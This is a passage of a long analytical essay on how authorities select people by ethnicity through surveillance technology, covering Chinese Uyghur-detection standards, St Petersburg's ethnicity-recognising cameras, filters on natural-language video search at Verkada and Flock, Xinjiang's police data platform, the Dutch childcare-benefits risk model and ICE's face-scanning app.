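Orders from public authorities are stronger evidence of demand. In 2017, IPVM obtained a draft standard from China's Ministry of Public Security for face recognition in surveillance systems. The draft, which the ministry never published, listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)" among the functions such systems should have. A related police standard published the same year included ethnicity and skin colour among the personal attributes to detect, but did not specify any ethnic groups. Later national and regional standards had similar entries, and one called for a score from 0 to 100 for membership of an ethnic group.

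These functions were officially only "recommended", but a supplier of the standards told IPVM that bidders should treat them as mandatory. Healy believes that "ethnicity" in the standards is shorthand for "Uyghur". The unpublished draft and the tenders (local authorities' invitations to bid for contracts) support this reading.

Healy quotes three tenders from outside Xinjiang. The city of Yulin, in the far south, wanted software that could label faces as Uyghur or Han, and a project in Gansu province, next to Xinjiang, required automatic labels for the same two groups. Suqian, near the east coast, wanted its system to analyse passers-by for age, sex, glasses and ethnicity, including whether they were Uyghurs. Few Uyghurs live in Yulin or Suqian, so most of the people such a system flagged as Uyghur there would probably not be Uyghur. The authorities ordered it anyway, perhaps because they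 particularly wanted to know about Uyghurs who were far from home.

In March 2021, IPVM reported that the suppliers Dahua and Hikvision had also helped write police standards that included racial and ethnic categories. A company that helped write a standard cannot easily say that it was only meeting its customer's requirements.

### Evidence of use in China

Healy's three examples are tenders, which show what buyers wanted but not whether the winning bidders delivered a working detector. IPVM, however, says it identified a dozen Chinese police departments that deployed the technology. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that the authorities were using a secret face recognition system that looked only for Uyghurs, based on their appearance, and kept records of their movements for police to search. The newspaper named Megvii as one of the companies that offered Uyghur recognition.

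The evidence about other companies varies in how much it shows. Hikvision demonstrated an "ethnic minority" detector at a conference in 2018 and described a camera on its Chinese website in 2019 as able to identify Uyghurs. In 2020, IPVM reported that Hikvision had admitted to offering minority recognition and had said it had cancelled the feature. Dahua's documents show that it offered police an automatic Uyghur warning, but not how many forces switched it on. The Huawei and Megvii report proves only that a test took place.

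Alibaba's function seems to have been meant for screening online content rather than helping police stop people in the street. A guide from its cloud division listed whether a face was Uyghur among the attributes its software could detect, as part of a service that screens pictures and videos for material such as pornography and political content. A customer could use it to flag a Uyghur's video for review or removal, even if the video was harmless.

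Most of this evidence comes from one organisation, IPVM, and dates from 2017 to 2021. IPVM openly campaigns against the technology, but its case rests largely on the companies' own documents, several of which the companies removed after IPVM asked about them. Nobody outside the police can say how many Chinese camera networks have an ethnic alarm switched on today. It is also unclear what happened to people after an alert. Healy gives no case of an officer stopping a particular person because of an alert, although cameras also feed Xinjiang's police data platform, which flags people whom the authorities consider a threat.

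### Four Russian suppliers

In 2021, IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm* reported that AxxonSoft, NtechLab, Tevian and VisionLabs offered functions that classify people by ethnicity. All four companies sold to the Russian government. Reuters published its own investigation based on these findings. Neither IPVM nor Reuters could confirm that Russian police used the functions, and Moscow's technology department, which runs the city's cameras, did not answer when asked.

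AxxonSoft makes software for managing video from many cameras. A guide to its face recognition product listed four values for ethnicity: "Mongoloid", "Negroid", "Caucasoid" and "East Indian". The company said it had inadvertently added the function along with other firms' recognition engines, and that the function did not meet its ethical standards. It removed the references from its documents and called a meeting of its product managers. In July 2021 it named the engines' makers as Tevian and VisionLabs and said it had disabled the function.

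VisionLabs offered an "ethnicity estimator" that sorted faces into Indian, Asian, Black and White. The company said that it used the estimator to check whether its face recognition worked equally well for each group, and that it had never licensed the estimator to anyone. It is unclear how this fits with AxxonSoft's account that engines from Tevian and VisionLabs brought ethnicity attributes into another company's product. VisionLabs may have offered the estimator only as a separate item but left traces of it in the software it supplied.

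NtechLab, whose software analysed footage from more than 100,000 cameras in Moscow, listed a "race" feature in its integration guide. It too said that recognising race helped to avoid bias, and that it had never delivered the function to a customer.

Checking accuracy across groups is a good reason to have ethnic labels, but a weak reason to put an ethnicity field in a product. A company can compare its system's error rates on test pictures that people have already labelled, without having the customer's cameras label anyone. If NtechLab and VisionLabs wanted the function only for testing, they could have kept it in their own laboratories and out of their product guides.

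Tevian, the frankest of the four, said that it supplied ethnicity classification with its other algorithms, without a separate licence, and so did not know which partners used it. It thought the likely uses were searching for suspects after a crime, analysing shop customers and detecting fraud. It said that for many clients the function was mainly a "check mark" to match competitors' feature lists, and that some of its main customers did not support it in their own software, so their users could not access it.

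Tevian called the idea of software alerting officers to ethnic minorities "frightful", but thought the categories were too broad and the precision too low for this to work. It also predicted that police would not need ethnic labels, because they would have everyone's photograph and could use ordinary face recognition.

### St Petersburg

Four years later, a Russian city bought the function openly. In February 2025, Oleg Kapitanov, who heads St Petersburg's committee on interethnic relations, announced that about 8,000 of the city's 102,000 cameras would recognise ethnicity. According to The Moscow Times' *St. Petersburg to Introduce Ethnicity Recognition Software in CCTV Cameras* (2025), the licence cost 38.4 million rubles, then about $434,000. That works out at

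38,400,000 ÷ 8,000 = 4,800 rubles per camera,

or about $54. The city did not have to install a single new camera for it.

Kapitanov said the system would help prevent "ethnic enclaves" and social tension. Other officials said it would help the city plan for large public events and send volunteers and officers who spoke the right languages. Valery Fadeyev, the chairman of Russia's presidential Human Rights Council, called the plan degrading to human dignity. Meduza's *Officials in St. Petersburg are about to equip surveillance cameras* quotes another of his objections, that Russian passports no longer even record nationality, which in Russia usually means ethnicity. The anti-discrimination group ADC Memorial (2025) called the plan ethnic profiling directed at migrants.

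The system was running by August 2025. Igor Nikonov, deputy chairman of St. Petersburg's informatisation committee, said that it recognised six types of "races and nationalities" and showed where certain groups were concentrated, and that law enforcement agencies then made decisions. He mentioned people from the Caucasus, Central Asia and East Asia, Europeans, and people of African descent. Earlier reports also mentioned South Asians. The Insider's *St. Petersburg rolls out cameras allegedly capable of recognizing the "ethnic affiliation" of passersby* reports that about 50,000 cameras had the function by then.

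Nobody has explained the rise from 8,000 cameras to 50,000. If the original licence covered all 50,000, the price falls to 768 rubles (less than $10) per camera, but the city may have bought more licences or Nikonov may have counted differently. *Surveillance of the population*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), repeats the larger figure but cites The Insider, so it isn't independent confirmation.

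Kapitanov described the system as a statistical tool, according to www1.ru's *Cameras in St. Petersburg Learn to Recognize Up to Six Types* (2025). A monthly count by district would differ from an alarm about one person, and there are no reports of individual alerts in St Petersburg. But Nikonov said that the police could use the system to monitor gatherings of immigrants and find overcrowded flats where many migrants register. Finding a flat requires much more precise information than a district total. Even a district total can lead to ethnic selection if the police respond by checking more papers there. Troitskiy's report for the Russian human rights organisation Memorial, *On New Methods, Regulations, and Technologies for Surveillance of Foreign Citizens*, places the system within a wider expansion of migrant surveillance since 2024.

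It is doubtful that the cameras can tell these groups apart. Konstantin Zatulin, a senior member of parliament who wants police to know offenders' nationality, said he did not see how anyone could determine it from a recording. AxxonSoft had told IPVM in 2021 that, according to the makers of its engines, the software could not tell Central Asian migrants from local citizens. Even perfect ethnic labels would not separate migrants from citizens, because a face does not show citizenship and about a fifth of Russia's population is not ethnically Russian, including many Kazakhs, Uzbeks and Tajiks.

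Errors can also mislead the police about whole districts. Suppose 20,000 people pass the cameras in each of two districts, including 400 Central Asians in the first and 800 in the second. The software detects 90 per cent of Central Asians and wrongly labels 3 per cent of everyone else as Central Asian. It would count 948 in the first district and 1,296 in the second, which ranks them correctly. If poor lighting doubled the false positive rate in the first district, its count would rise to 1,536. Police using the counts to direct patrols would then wrongly choose the first district, and people there would face more checks.

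Nikonov promised crime-solving statistics at the end of 2025. None seem to have appeared by the autumn of 2026, and the city has not published any accuracy measurements either. The network has kept growing. Fontanka's *Петербургу понадобится ещё 7 лет, чтобы камеры смогли охватить весь город* (2026) reports that the network should reach 118,000 cameras by the end of the year. In September, the city connected a shopping centre's outdoor cameras for the first time, according to Piter TV's *В Петербурге впервые подключили камеры торгового комплекса к "Безопасному городу"*.

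The city is also giving existing cameras new tasks. Piter TV's *В Петербурге ИИ-камеры начнут штрафовать за незаконные вывески*, on the use of AI to find illegal shop signs, reports that more than 80,000 cameras are connected to an AI module. A new agreement lets officials configure the module to look for breaches of the city's maintenance rules in chosen areas. A deputy governor said other agencies could reuse finished AI tools at no extra cost. The agreement has nothing to do with ethnicity, but it shows how easily a camera network can be put to a new use once the software is in place.

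Moscow's police have moved closer to what Tevian predicted. In August 2026, they detained about 140 foreigners in the metro using what they called the latest technology. Radio Azattyk's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* reports that, according to the interior ministry, the detainees had broken migration law and were on a register. A system that matches faces to a register identifies particular people, so it does not need an ethnicity field. Removing ethnic categories from camera software would not have prevented this operation.

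### Who could have removed the function

In the Russian products, the function often came with the recognition engine. One developer writes an engine, many companies build it into their products, and some of them may never read the full list of attributes. AxxonSoft's response shows that a company using another developer's engine can switch the function off quickly, but its decision protected only its own customers. Tevian and VisionLabs could have removed the attribute for every company that used their engines, and Tevian's remark about check marks suggests it would have lost little business by doing so.

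In China, the police ministry's standards encouraged ethnicity detection and local authorities included it in their tenders, so a supplier that refused to provide it would probably have lost the contract to a competitor. The most effective remedy would have been for the ministry to delete one line from its standards. Two of the largest suppliers also had some influence because they helped write those standards. Huawei could have removed "Uyghur alert" from the list of functions it tested, which would have made it harder for Megvii to sell the alarm on Huawei's equipment. NVIDIA could only have tried to control who bought its chips, because a general-purpose chip contains no ethnicity function to remove.

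St Petersburg added the function to cameras it already owned. Its contractor, Hitech-Integratsiya, could have declined the work, though another firm might have accepted it. The city government could switch the function off without removing any cameras, but a later government could restore it just as easily.

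## Searching video in everyday language, and filters on search terms

The Chinese and Russian suppliers put an ethnicity field in their software, so they could also take it out. Newer video search has no such field to remove. An operator types a description, such as "person on a skateboard", and the software returns the footage that fits it best. If the description names an ethnic group, the software will search for that too, unless a query filter stops it. A query filter is software that blocks or warns about certain search terms before a search runs.

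### How a description finds a picture

A vision-language model can categorize a face by finding the sentence that best matches it. Video search makes the same comparison in reverse, starting with a sentence and looking for the pictures that best match it.

Verkada, an American security camera maker, uses an open-source version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI created in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Picture and text embeddings are the same length, so the software can compare them.

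The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query vector q and a picture vector v,

similarity = (q · v) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖v‖).

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The bottom is the two vectors' lengths multiplied together, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

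Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the query "person with a yellow umbrella" becomes (2, 1, 2). Picture A, of a woman with a yellow umbrella, is (2, 2, 1). Picture B, of a man with a yellow bag, is (1, −2, 2), and picture C, of a parked van, is (−2, 2, 1). All four vectors have length 3, so the similarities are

A: (4 + 2 + 2) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.89
B: (2 − 2 + 4) ÷ 9 ≈ 0.44
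C: (−4 + 2 + 2) ÷ 9 = 0.

If the software shows only pictures that score above 0.8, the operator sees the woman with the umbrella. In practice, CLIP first scales every vector to length 1. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the dot product then equals the cosine similarity, so the computer can skip dividing by the vectors' lengths.

Most of the processing happens before anyone searches. Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* explains that the company's cameras crop each person or vehicle out of the footage, and its servers turn the crop into a vector and store it. A search then only has to encode the query and compare it with the stored vectors. Verkada handles more than 800 million new vectors a day for over 31,000 organisations. It prefers showing too many results to showing too few, and leaves the customer to discard the wrong ones.

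### Selection without an ethnicity field

Verkada's older search had a fixed menu of attributes, such as clothing colour and vehicle type. In its launch post for the new search, Verkada presented the removal of that restriction as the main benefit. The change also removes most of the work of selecting people by ethnicity. The makers of Uyghur detectors had to collect and label thousands of faces, whereas a user of the new search only has to enter a description. An inspector will find no entry for ethnicity in the list of attributes, because whatever the model has learned about ethnic appearance is spread across the numbers in every vector.

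In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP's developers wrote that people could adapt the model to new uses with little or no extra training, and that several of the abilities they had measured could be used for surveillance. They also tested CLIP on FairFace pictures. With no training for the task, it gave the expected race label to 58.3 per cent of White faces. That is a poor score, and later models have done better.

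*Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models* (Stanley, 2025), an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), compares newer vision-language models with older video software, which could detect only the things its makers had laboriously trained it on. A newer model might find a zebra without having seen a picture of one, because it has learned from text that a zebra is like a horse with stripes. It is uncertain how far this extends to a small minority with few captioned pictures online. Users can also give the newer software standing instructions in everyday language. One of Stanley's examples is a request for an alert whenever a Black man enters the neighbourhood.

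Stanley also points to the low price of analysing images. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that Google's Gemini could analyse all 68,000 pictures in his photo library for $1.68. At that rate, analysing one picture of each of a million passers-by would cost about $25. Stanley puts streaming video at roughly 10 cents an hour. At that price, a camera running all day would cost $876 a year, far more than the $54 per camera that St Petersburg paid for its ethnicity licence. These are rough figures from early 2025, but they suggest that a city with thousands of cameras had little to gain from streaming everything to a general-purpose model. The low price matters more to a shop or a residents' association, which could never have commissioned an ethnic classifier.

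Some products also send alerts. Verkada's *Introducing AI-powered alerts* says that customers can type a description and be alerted when something matches it. Without a filter on these descriptions, a customer could type one sentence to create an equivalent of the "Uyghur alert" that Huawei and Megvii tested.

### Verkada's filter

In an August 2024 white paper, Verkada lists the kinds of search it prohibits, including searches for a person's race, ethnicity, nationality or religious beliefs, the names of particular people, and subjective descriptions such as "attractive". The software checks each query against a list of banned words and phrases, and if it finds one, it rejects the search and hides any results. Verkada also sends queries to a moderation service run by OpenAI and has trained its own language model to identify inappropriate queries. Administrators can review their organisation's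 queries in an audit log, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada AI-powered search* also notes.

Verkada tested its model against two others. The first column of figures gives the share of inappropriate queries that each model caught, and the second gives the share of its "inappropriate" labels that were correct.

| Model | Inappropriate queries caught | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unmodified | 87% | 31% |
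| GPT-4 | 67% | 58% |
| Verkada's version of Mistral-7B | 79% | 96% |

The unmodified Mistral model caught the most prohibited searches, but more than two thirds of its flags were mistaken, and customers would soon have lost patience with it. Verkada accepted a lower catch rate in exchange for far fewer false alarms. The company says it did not want moderation to be so restrictive that it spoiled the product.

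In the published results, which are from 2024, the model catches 79 per cent of inappropriate queries. This figure covers all the prohibited categories together, so it does not show how well the model recognises ethnic terms. A filter that blocks most attempts and records the queries will probably deter a bored security guard, but it offers much less protection against someone who is prepared to keep trying, at least if no administrator reads the log.

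### Flock Safety's FreeForm

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, runs a network of more than 120,000 licence-plate readers used by thousands of American police agencies. Its FreeForm tool lets officers search in plain language. They can describe only vehicles when searching plate readers, but they can also describe people when searching Flock's video cameras. According to Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, a search can include cameras shared by other agencies and by businesses, and officers can ask for an alert when a match appears.

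In July 2026, 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported that police had used the tool at least hundreds of times to look for people. Their search descriptions sometimes included the person's race or signs of the person's politics, and some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Flock denies that anyone can search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality, according to Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026). But one of the logged searches that Jalopnik reproduces includes a person's race, hair colour and clothes.

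WIRED later reconstructed part of the police interface from the code that Flock sends to officers' browsers. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that WIRED found blocks on some terms related to race, ethnicity and religion, as well as a watch list that monitors part of a city until someone who fits a description appears. Officers may have run the logged searches before Flock added the blocks, or the blocks may miss some of those searches. Flock's servers may also apply rules that the browser code doesn't show.

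Flock's own account leaves it unclear whether an officer who searches for a religious symbol gets a warning or no results at all. Thomas (2026) writes in *Understanding Flock’s Testing and Development Program*, on the company's website, that searches containing racial slurs, sexual innuendo or a person's name return no results. A search that might touch on freedom of speech, religion or assembly brings up a warning, and if the officer goes ahead, the search goes to a superior for review. But Thomas also says that the software should block searches for religious and national symbols on cars. In a demonstration in the city of Dunwoody, an employee searched for a Star of David, which the filter blocked, and for a cowboy hat, which it allowed.

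None of the rules that Thomas lists clearly covers an ordinary, inoffensive word for an ethnic group. Nor do the categories in *Overview of AI Hub*, a guide from another camera maker, VIVOTEK, which deal with profanity, slurs and hate speech. Such filters seem to come from the moderation of online comments, where the words themselves cause the harm. A video search harms the people in the footage even when the wording is polite, because an operator who uses a neutral word for a minority selects the same people as one who uses a slur.

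Flock has a separate filter for searches of its licence-plate records. The digital rights group EFF found hundreds of these searches that named Roma. According to Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025), the filter blocks searches connected with immigration enforcement or reproductive care. Flock turns it on automatically in states whose laws clearly prohibit such searches, and elsewhere each agency's administrators decide. The system does not store or log the searches it blocks, so no one can find out later how often officers tried.

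In August 2026, after months of criticism, Flock announced further changes. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, report that by 1 January every police customer will have to use an audit tool that flags abnormal searches and locks the user out until the agency has reviewed them. Officers will also have to enter a case code before each search, with an override for emergencies. Flock is cutting the standard storage period from 30 days to seven and will let agencies choose the types of offence for which outsiders may search their data. There is no mention of race in searches for people in any of the announced changes.

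In its reply, the ACLU (2026) called the shorter storage period a possible step in the right direction, though it had recommended 48 hours. It harshly criticized most of the rest. Flock had already tried to screen officers' reasons for searching, but officers had found that meaningless text was accepted. When Flock replaced the text box with a menu, officers could choose an acceptable reason from the list even if it was untrue.

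The ACLU also objected that nobody independent has evaluated the audit tool. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees in August after the voluntary version of the tool alerted it to misuse, including searches for friends and family. But the ACLU argues that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether Flock is catching 95 per cent of them or 5 per cent. Ethnic selection poses a further difficulty. A department has every reason to punish an officer who stalks a former partner, but if its own commanders want a minority watched, the searches will not look abnormal to the people who review them.

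### One suspect or a whole group

Police have a reasonable argument against blocking every ethnic term. A witness who describes a robber may well mention race, along with height and clothing. If officers must ignore race, they may waste time on footage of people who do not fit the description, or even stop some of them.

A search for a suspect starts from a crime and concerns one person. Ethnicity is one of several details in a witness's description, and police can limit the search to the streets and hours around the crime. Once they find the person, they have no reason to keep looking. A search for an ethnic group has no such endpoint because every member is a match, and nobody it finds can clear themselves with an alibi.

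Suppose someone commits a robbery near the bridge in the invented country, and a witness describes a northern man in a yellow coat. Nearby cameras recorded 2,000 people in that hour, including 200 northerners. Ten people wore yellow coats, and one of them was a northern man. If the filter blocks "northerner", detectives can search for yellow coats and watch ten clips instead of one, which takes a few more minutes. The broader search may even be better, because if the witness was wrong about the robber's ethnicity, he will be among the ten, but a search that included the ethnic term could have left him out.

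Now suppose the witness noticed only that the robber was a northern man. The block hinders detectives much more, because they have nothing else to search for. But if half the northerners were men, an unfiltered search would return about 100 people, at least 99 of them innocent, so it would in effect be a group search. A ban on ethnic terms therefore hinders an investigation least when the description is detailed, and most when the search would sweep in the most innocent people.

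Both kinds of search can use identical words, so a filter on search terms cannot distinguish them. Flock's case code will show that a case exists, but not that a witness mentioned ethnicity, so somebody would have to read the witness's statement. A vendor that wanted to accommodate the police argument could allow an ethnic term only in a single search of a few hours' footage, after a second person had checked the statement, and never in a standing alert.

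### Limits of filtering words

Proxies are the hardest problem for a filter. Whether a description stands in for ethnicity depends on who lives near the camera. Clothing that points to a minority in one town may not point to any group in the next. A company that sells to the whole country cannot list every such description, and trying to would block many of the ordinary searches for clothes and belongings that customers bought the product for. The bans on religious terms catch only the obvious proxies.

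A warning is also much weaker than a block, because it leaves the decision to the officer and any later review to a superior. This may work well against an officer who acts alone, but at the invented checkpoint the superior is the commander who wants northerners stopped. Verkada's audit logs have the same weakness, since they go to the customer's own administrators. Of the measures that Verkada and Flock describe, only a block that the customer cannot switch off restrains the customer itself.

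Even then, the vendor can remove the filter whenever it wants. Verkada says that it can update its list of banned terms in minutes. That is useful when its engineers discover a gap, but the company could remove a term just as quickly, and people outside it might never know. The filter is also part of Verkada's product, not the open-source model underneath, so another company can build a similar search without a filter.

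The fixed menu that free-text search replaced was in one respect a better safeguard, because it limited users to the options its makers had listed, whereas a filtered search box allows any search that the filter fails to recognise. However, a factory cannot use a menu to look for a person driving a forklift unless someone has added that option. Many customers could accept this limit, and a buyer who needs only clothing colours and vehicle types could ask for the menu and have the search box turned off.

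## Selection through police records, risk scores and officers' choices

An authority can select people by ethnicity without software that infers it from their faces. Police in Xinjiang used records of phone calls, travel and petrol purchases. The Dutch tax office put nationality into a model that chose which parents to check for errors and fraud. In Minnesota, a federal judge found strong evidence that immigration agents had stopped people because of their race or ethnicity. Several witnesses said agents had then scanned their faces or tried to.

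### Xinjiang's police data platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines records about everyone in Xinjiang and links them to national identity numbers. It takes in data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones, as well as records of electricity use and visits to petrol stations. It flags apparent irregularities for an official to investigate.

Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in 2019. The organisation had obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they could study the app's forms, menus and source code, but not the central system.

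Much of the platform seemed to run on simple if-then rules. If the person buying petrol for a car was not its registered owner, the platform alerted an official, who had to find out why. Other rules picked out people who used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad "too long", left the district where they were registered or used somebody else's phone. Officials also had to record whether people used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp.

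Each alert opened a form. For high electricity use, the official could choose an explanation, such as new appliances, renovation or farming, or report that there was none. The official then stated whether the police should investigate further.

The platform also worked at checkpoints, where equipment recognised people by their identity card, face or phone. The app's code contained three instructions for a person it picked out: collect information, hold for questioning or arrest immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm as he entered a shopping mall, a week after his release from several weeks in a police detention centre. The police told him that the list changed every day and that he should stay away from public places.

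### From a flag to a camp

A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture lists more than 2,000 people held in "political education" camps between 2016 and 2018, with the reason for each detention and the batch in which the platform had picked the person out. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes how the organisation checked the list. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as close relatives, and 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers led to WeChat accounts, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu.

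One woman, "Ms. T", was on the list for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the entry gave their length to the second. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, her sister answered. The sister had heard that Ms. T was now working in a factory and could go home only at weekends.

Other people were in the camps for studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil, using a file-sharing app, repeatedly switching off their phones or travelling to another city. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. Some entries gave little more than the person's age, describing them as untrustworthy and born after the 1980s.

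Some of these reasons were close proxies for being Uyghur. Uyghurs are mostly Muslim, so a rule against unauthorised religious study or pilgrimage mainly affects them and other Muslim minorities. The platform also flagged people because a relative had gone abroad, bought a new phone number or come under suspicion, which widened the effect because relatives usually belong to the same ethnic group.

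Electricity use and petrol purchases are much poorer proxies, because Han residents also renovate their kitchens and borrow cars. Such rules mattered because there were so many. Suppose that 20 unrelated rules each flag 5 per cent of people in a year. About 36 per cent of people (0.95²⁰) would escape all of them, and the other 64 per cent would receive at least one flag. Officials would then have a reason to investigate most of the population, and could select by ethnicity when they decide whom to detain.

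The Aksu list fits this explanation. It appears to come from an area where 80 per cent of residents are Uyghur, and Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on it is Uyghur. If officials had detained people regardless of ethnicity, about 400 of the 2,000 people listed would have belonged to other groups.

The officials who checked the platform's alerts were a weak safeguard. One told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that every district had an arrest quota, so officials began to detain drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. Later, exhausted colleagues asked leading questions and recorded that everything was fine. Whether an alert led to someone being sent to a camp could therefore depend on the quota and how tired the official was.

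The Chinese government says it needs this surveillance to fight separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang had suffered violence, including the bombing of a market in Urumqi in 2014. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said that nearly 13,000 terrorists had been arrested there since 2014. Officials have said that the technology targets criminals "with precision". They called the camps vocational training centres. A photograph in TRT World's *HRW* (2020) shows workers walking past the fence of one.

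The list is hard to reconcile with the claim of precision. It gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10 per cent of the detentions, and it contains no accusation that any of those people planned or committed violence. About four in five of them were detained because of something a relative had done. The rest, roughly 40 people out of 2,000, had themselves downloaded or shared material that the authorities considered extremist.

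These documents date from 2016 to 2020, and nobody outside the government can say how the platform works today. But it may have spread. A January 2020 procurement notice shows that the state-owned company behind it built a similar system for about $43 million in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia. That region has China's highest concentration of Hui, another mostly Muslim minority.

### Nationality in a Dutch benefits model

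The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk model to decide which applications its staff should check by hand. The model was trained on earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application using inputs that included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The applications with the highest scores went to an official, who did not see what had raised the score.

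A model of this kind can rate foreigners as riskier even if they make no more mistakes than anyone else. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and 10 per cent of each group make an error. If staff have checked 200 of the Dutch applications and 600 of the foreign ones, they will have found about 20 errors among the Dutch and 60 among the foreigners. A model that counts every unchecked application as correct will estimate that foreigners make three times as many errors. It will then select more foreign applications for checking, and staff will find more errors there.

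The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in a July 2020 report that the tax office did not need nationality in its risk model and that using it there was discriminatory. The office had also kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which have no bearing on the allowance. In May 2018 it still held such records on about 1.4 million people, more than four years after it should have deleted them.

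Staff also used nationality to look for organised fraud. After a report about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they retrieved data on some 6,000 applicants who held or had once held that nationality. Even if everyone in the report had been guilty, more than 97 per cent of the 6,000 had given the office no reason to look at them. In December 2021 the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million.

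In the wider scandal, the tax office had treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature, as fraud and demanded the whole allowance back, often tens of thousands of euros. Some parents lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry called the scandal an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned over it the following month. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the state has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

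Those totals do not measure the effect of the nationality input. Many parents got into trouble through fraud investigations that did not start with the model, and the harsh repayment rules ruined Dutch families too. Nationality is also an imprecise proxy for ethnicity. The model would have marked a German as foreign but not a Dutch citizen with Moroccan parents. The records of second nationalities posed a greater risk of ethnic selection, because they let staff search for Dutch citizens by their family's origin.

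### Dutch border police profiles

A risk profile can also be a short description that an officer keeps in mind. The Royal Marechaussee, a Dutch military police force, spot-checks travellers arriving from other countries in the Schengen area, where there are normally no passport controls. In April 2018 its officers took Mpanzu Bamenga, a city councillor in Eindhoven, out of a line of passengers from Rome. The force later said he matched a profile of Nigerian money smugglers because he was walking fast, was well dressed and did not look Dutch.

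Without the criterion about looking Dutch, that profile would fit many business travellers in Europe. Ethnicity was formally one of three factors, but it largely determined who was selected.

Bamenga sued the state together with another citizen and several organisations, including Amnesty International. In 2021 a district court in The Hague ruled against them, accepting that officers could consider ethnicity as long as it was not the only factor. The court of appeal overturned that decision on 14 February 2023. It held that treating people differently because of race requires very weighty reasons, even when race is only one of several factors, and that the state had not given any. Many Dutch citizens are not white, so a traveller's skin colour is a poor guide to their nationality or right to be in the country.

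The court prohibited the Marechaussee from using race in its risk profiles and when deciding whom to stop during these checks. The force had already announced in late 2021 that it would remove ethnicity from its profiles. The ruling does not directly cover checks by the ordinary police.

### Choosing whose face to scan

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has given agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Agents point the phone at a person's face, and government systems compare the picture with existing records. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that the app returns biographical details and shows whether the person is under an order to leave the country. The app draws on databases of more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning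 App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

*Mobile Fortify*, an entry in DHS's inventory of its AI systems, gives the app's start date as 20 May 2025 and lists its demographic variables as "None". That may well be accurate, because the app identifies individuals, which doesn't require an ethnic label. But the agent decides whom to scan and can choose them by ethnicity.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the people in a town are in the country unlawfully, and that the share is the same among its northern minority as among everyone else. Agents scan 500 northerners and 100 other people with an app that makes no mistakes. It will identify 25 northerners and 5 others as being there unlawfully. The difference arises only because the agents scanned more northerners, but it can make northerners seem to be the problem. The agents will also have stopped 475 northerners who had done nothing wrong,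 compared with 95 other people.

404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* cites an official's testimony that the app returned two different wrong names for one detained woman, although ICE has called the app's results "definitive". More accurate matching would help people like her, but it would not change whom agents stop.

People cannot refuse a face scan, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years even when there is no match, according to a DHS privacy document summarised in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. If agents mostly scan one minority, its members, including citizens, will be overrepresented in the stored pictures.

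In January 2026, eight months after Mobile Fortify's launch, DHS released an inventory that listed the app's testing, impact assessment, operator training and appeal process as still in progress. A privacy assessment was mandatory, but officials decided that existing documents were sufficient, a decision that the privacy group EPIC (2025) complained about. Federal rules required agencies to stop using high-impact AI systems that lacked the required safeguards by 3 April 2026. DHS didn't update its inventory until July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes a policy analyst asking what had happened in between.

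### The Minnesota operation

Between December 2025 and February 2026, DHS sent about 3,000 agents to Minnesota in what it called its largest operation ever. It said it was looking for fraudsters, thieves and drug traffickers, according to Global News. Three American citizens, two of Somali descent and one Latino, sued with the ACLU's help, claiming that agents were stopping people because of their ethnicity.

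The lead plaintiff, Mubashir Hussen, was on his way to lunch in Minneapolis when masked agents seized him. In the ACLU's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), his lawyers say he repeatedly told the agents that he was a citizen and that they replied, "That don't matter." They refused to look at a picture of his passport card but kept insisting on scanning his face, which they eventually did at an ICE office seven miles away. The memorandum also describes agents asking two Latina women for identification but not the ten or so white bystanders.

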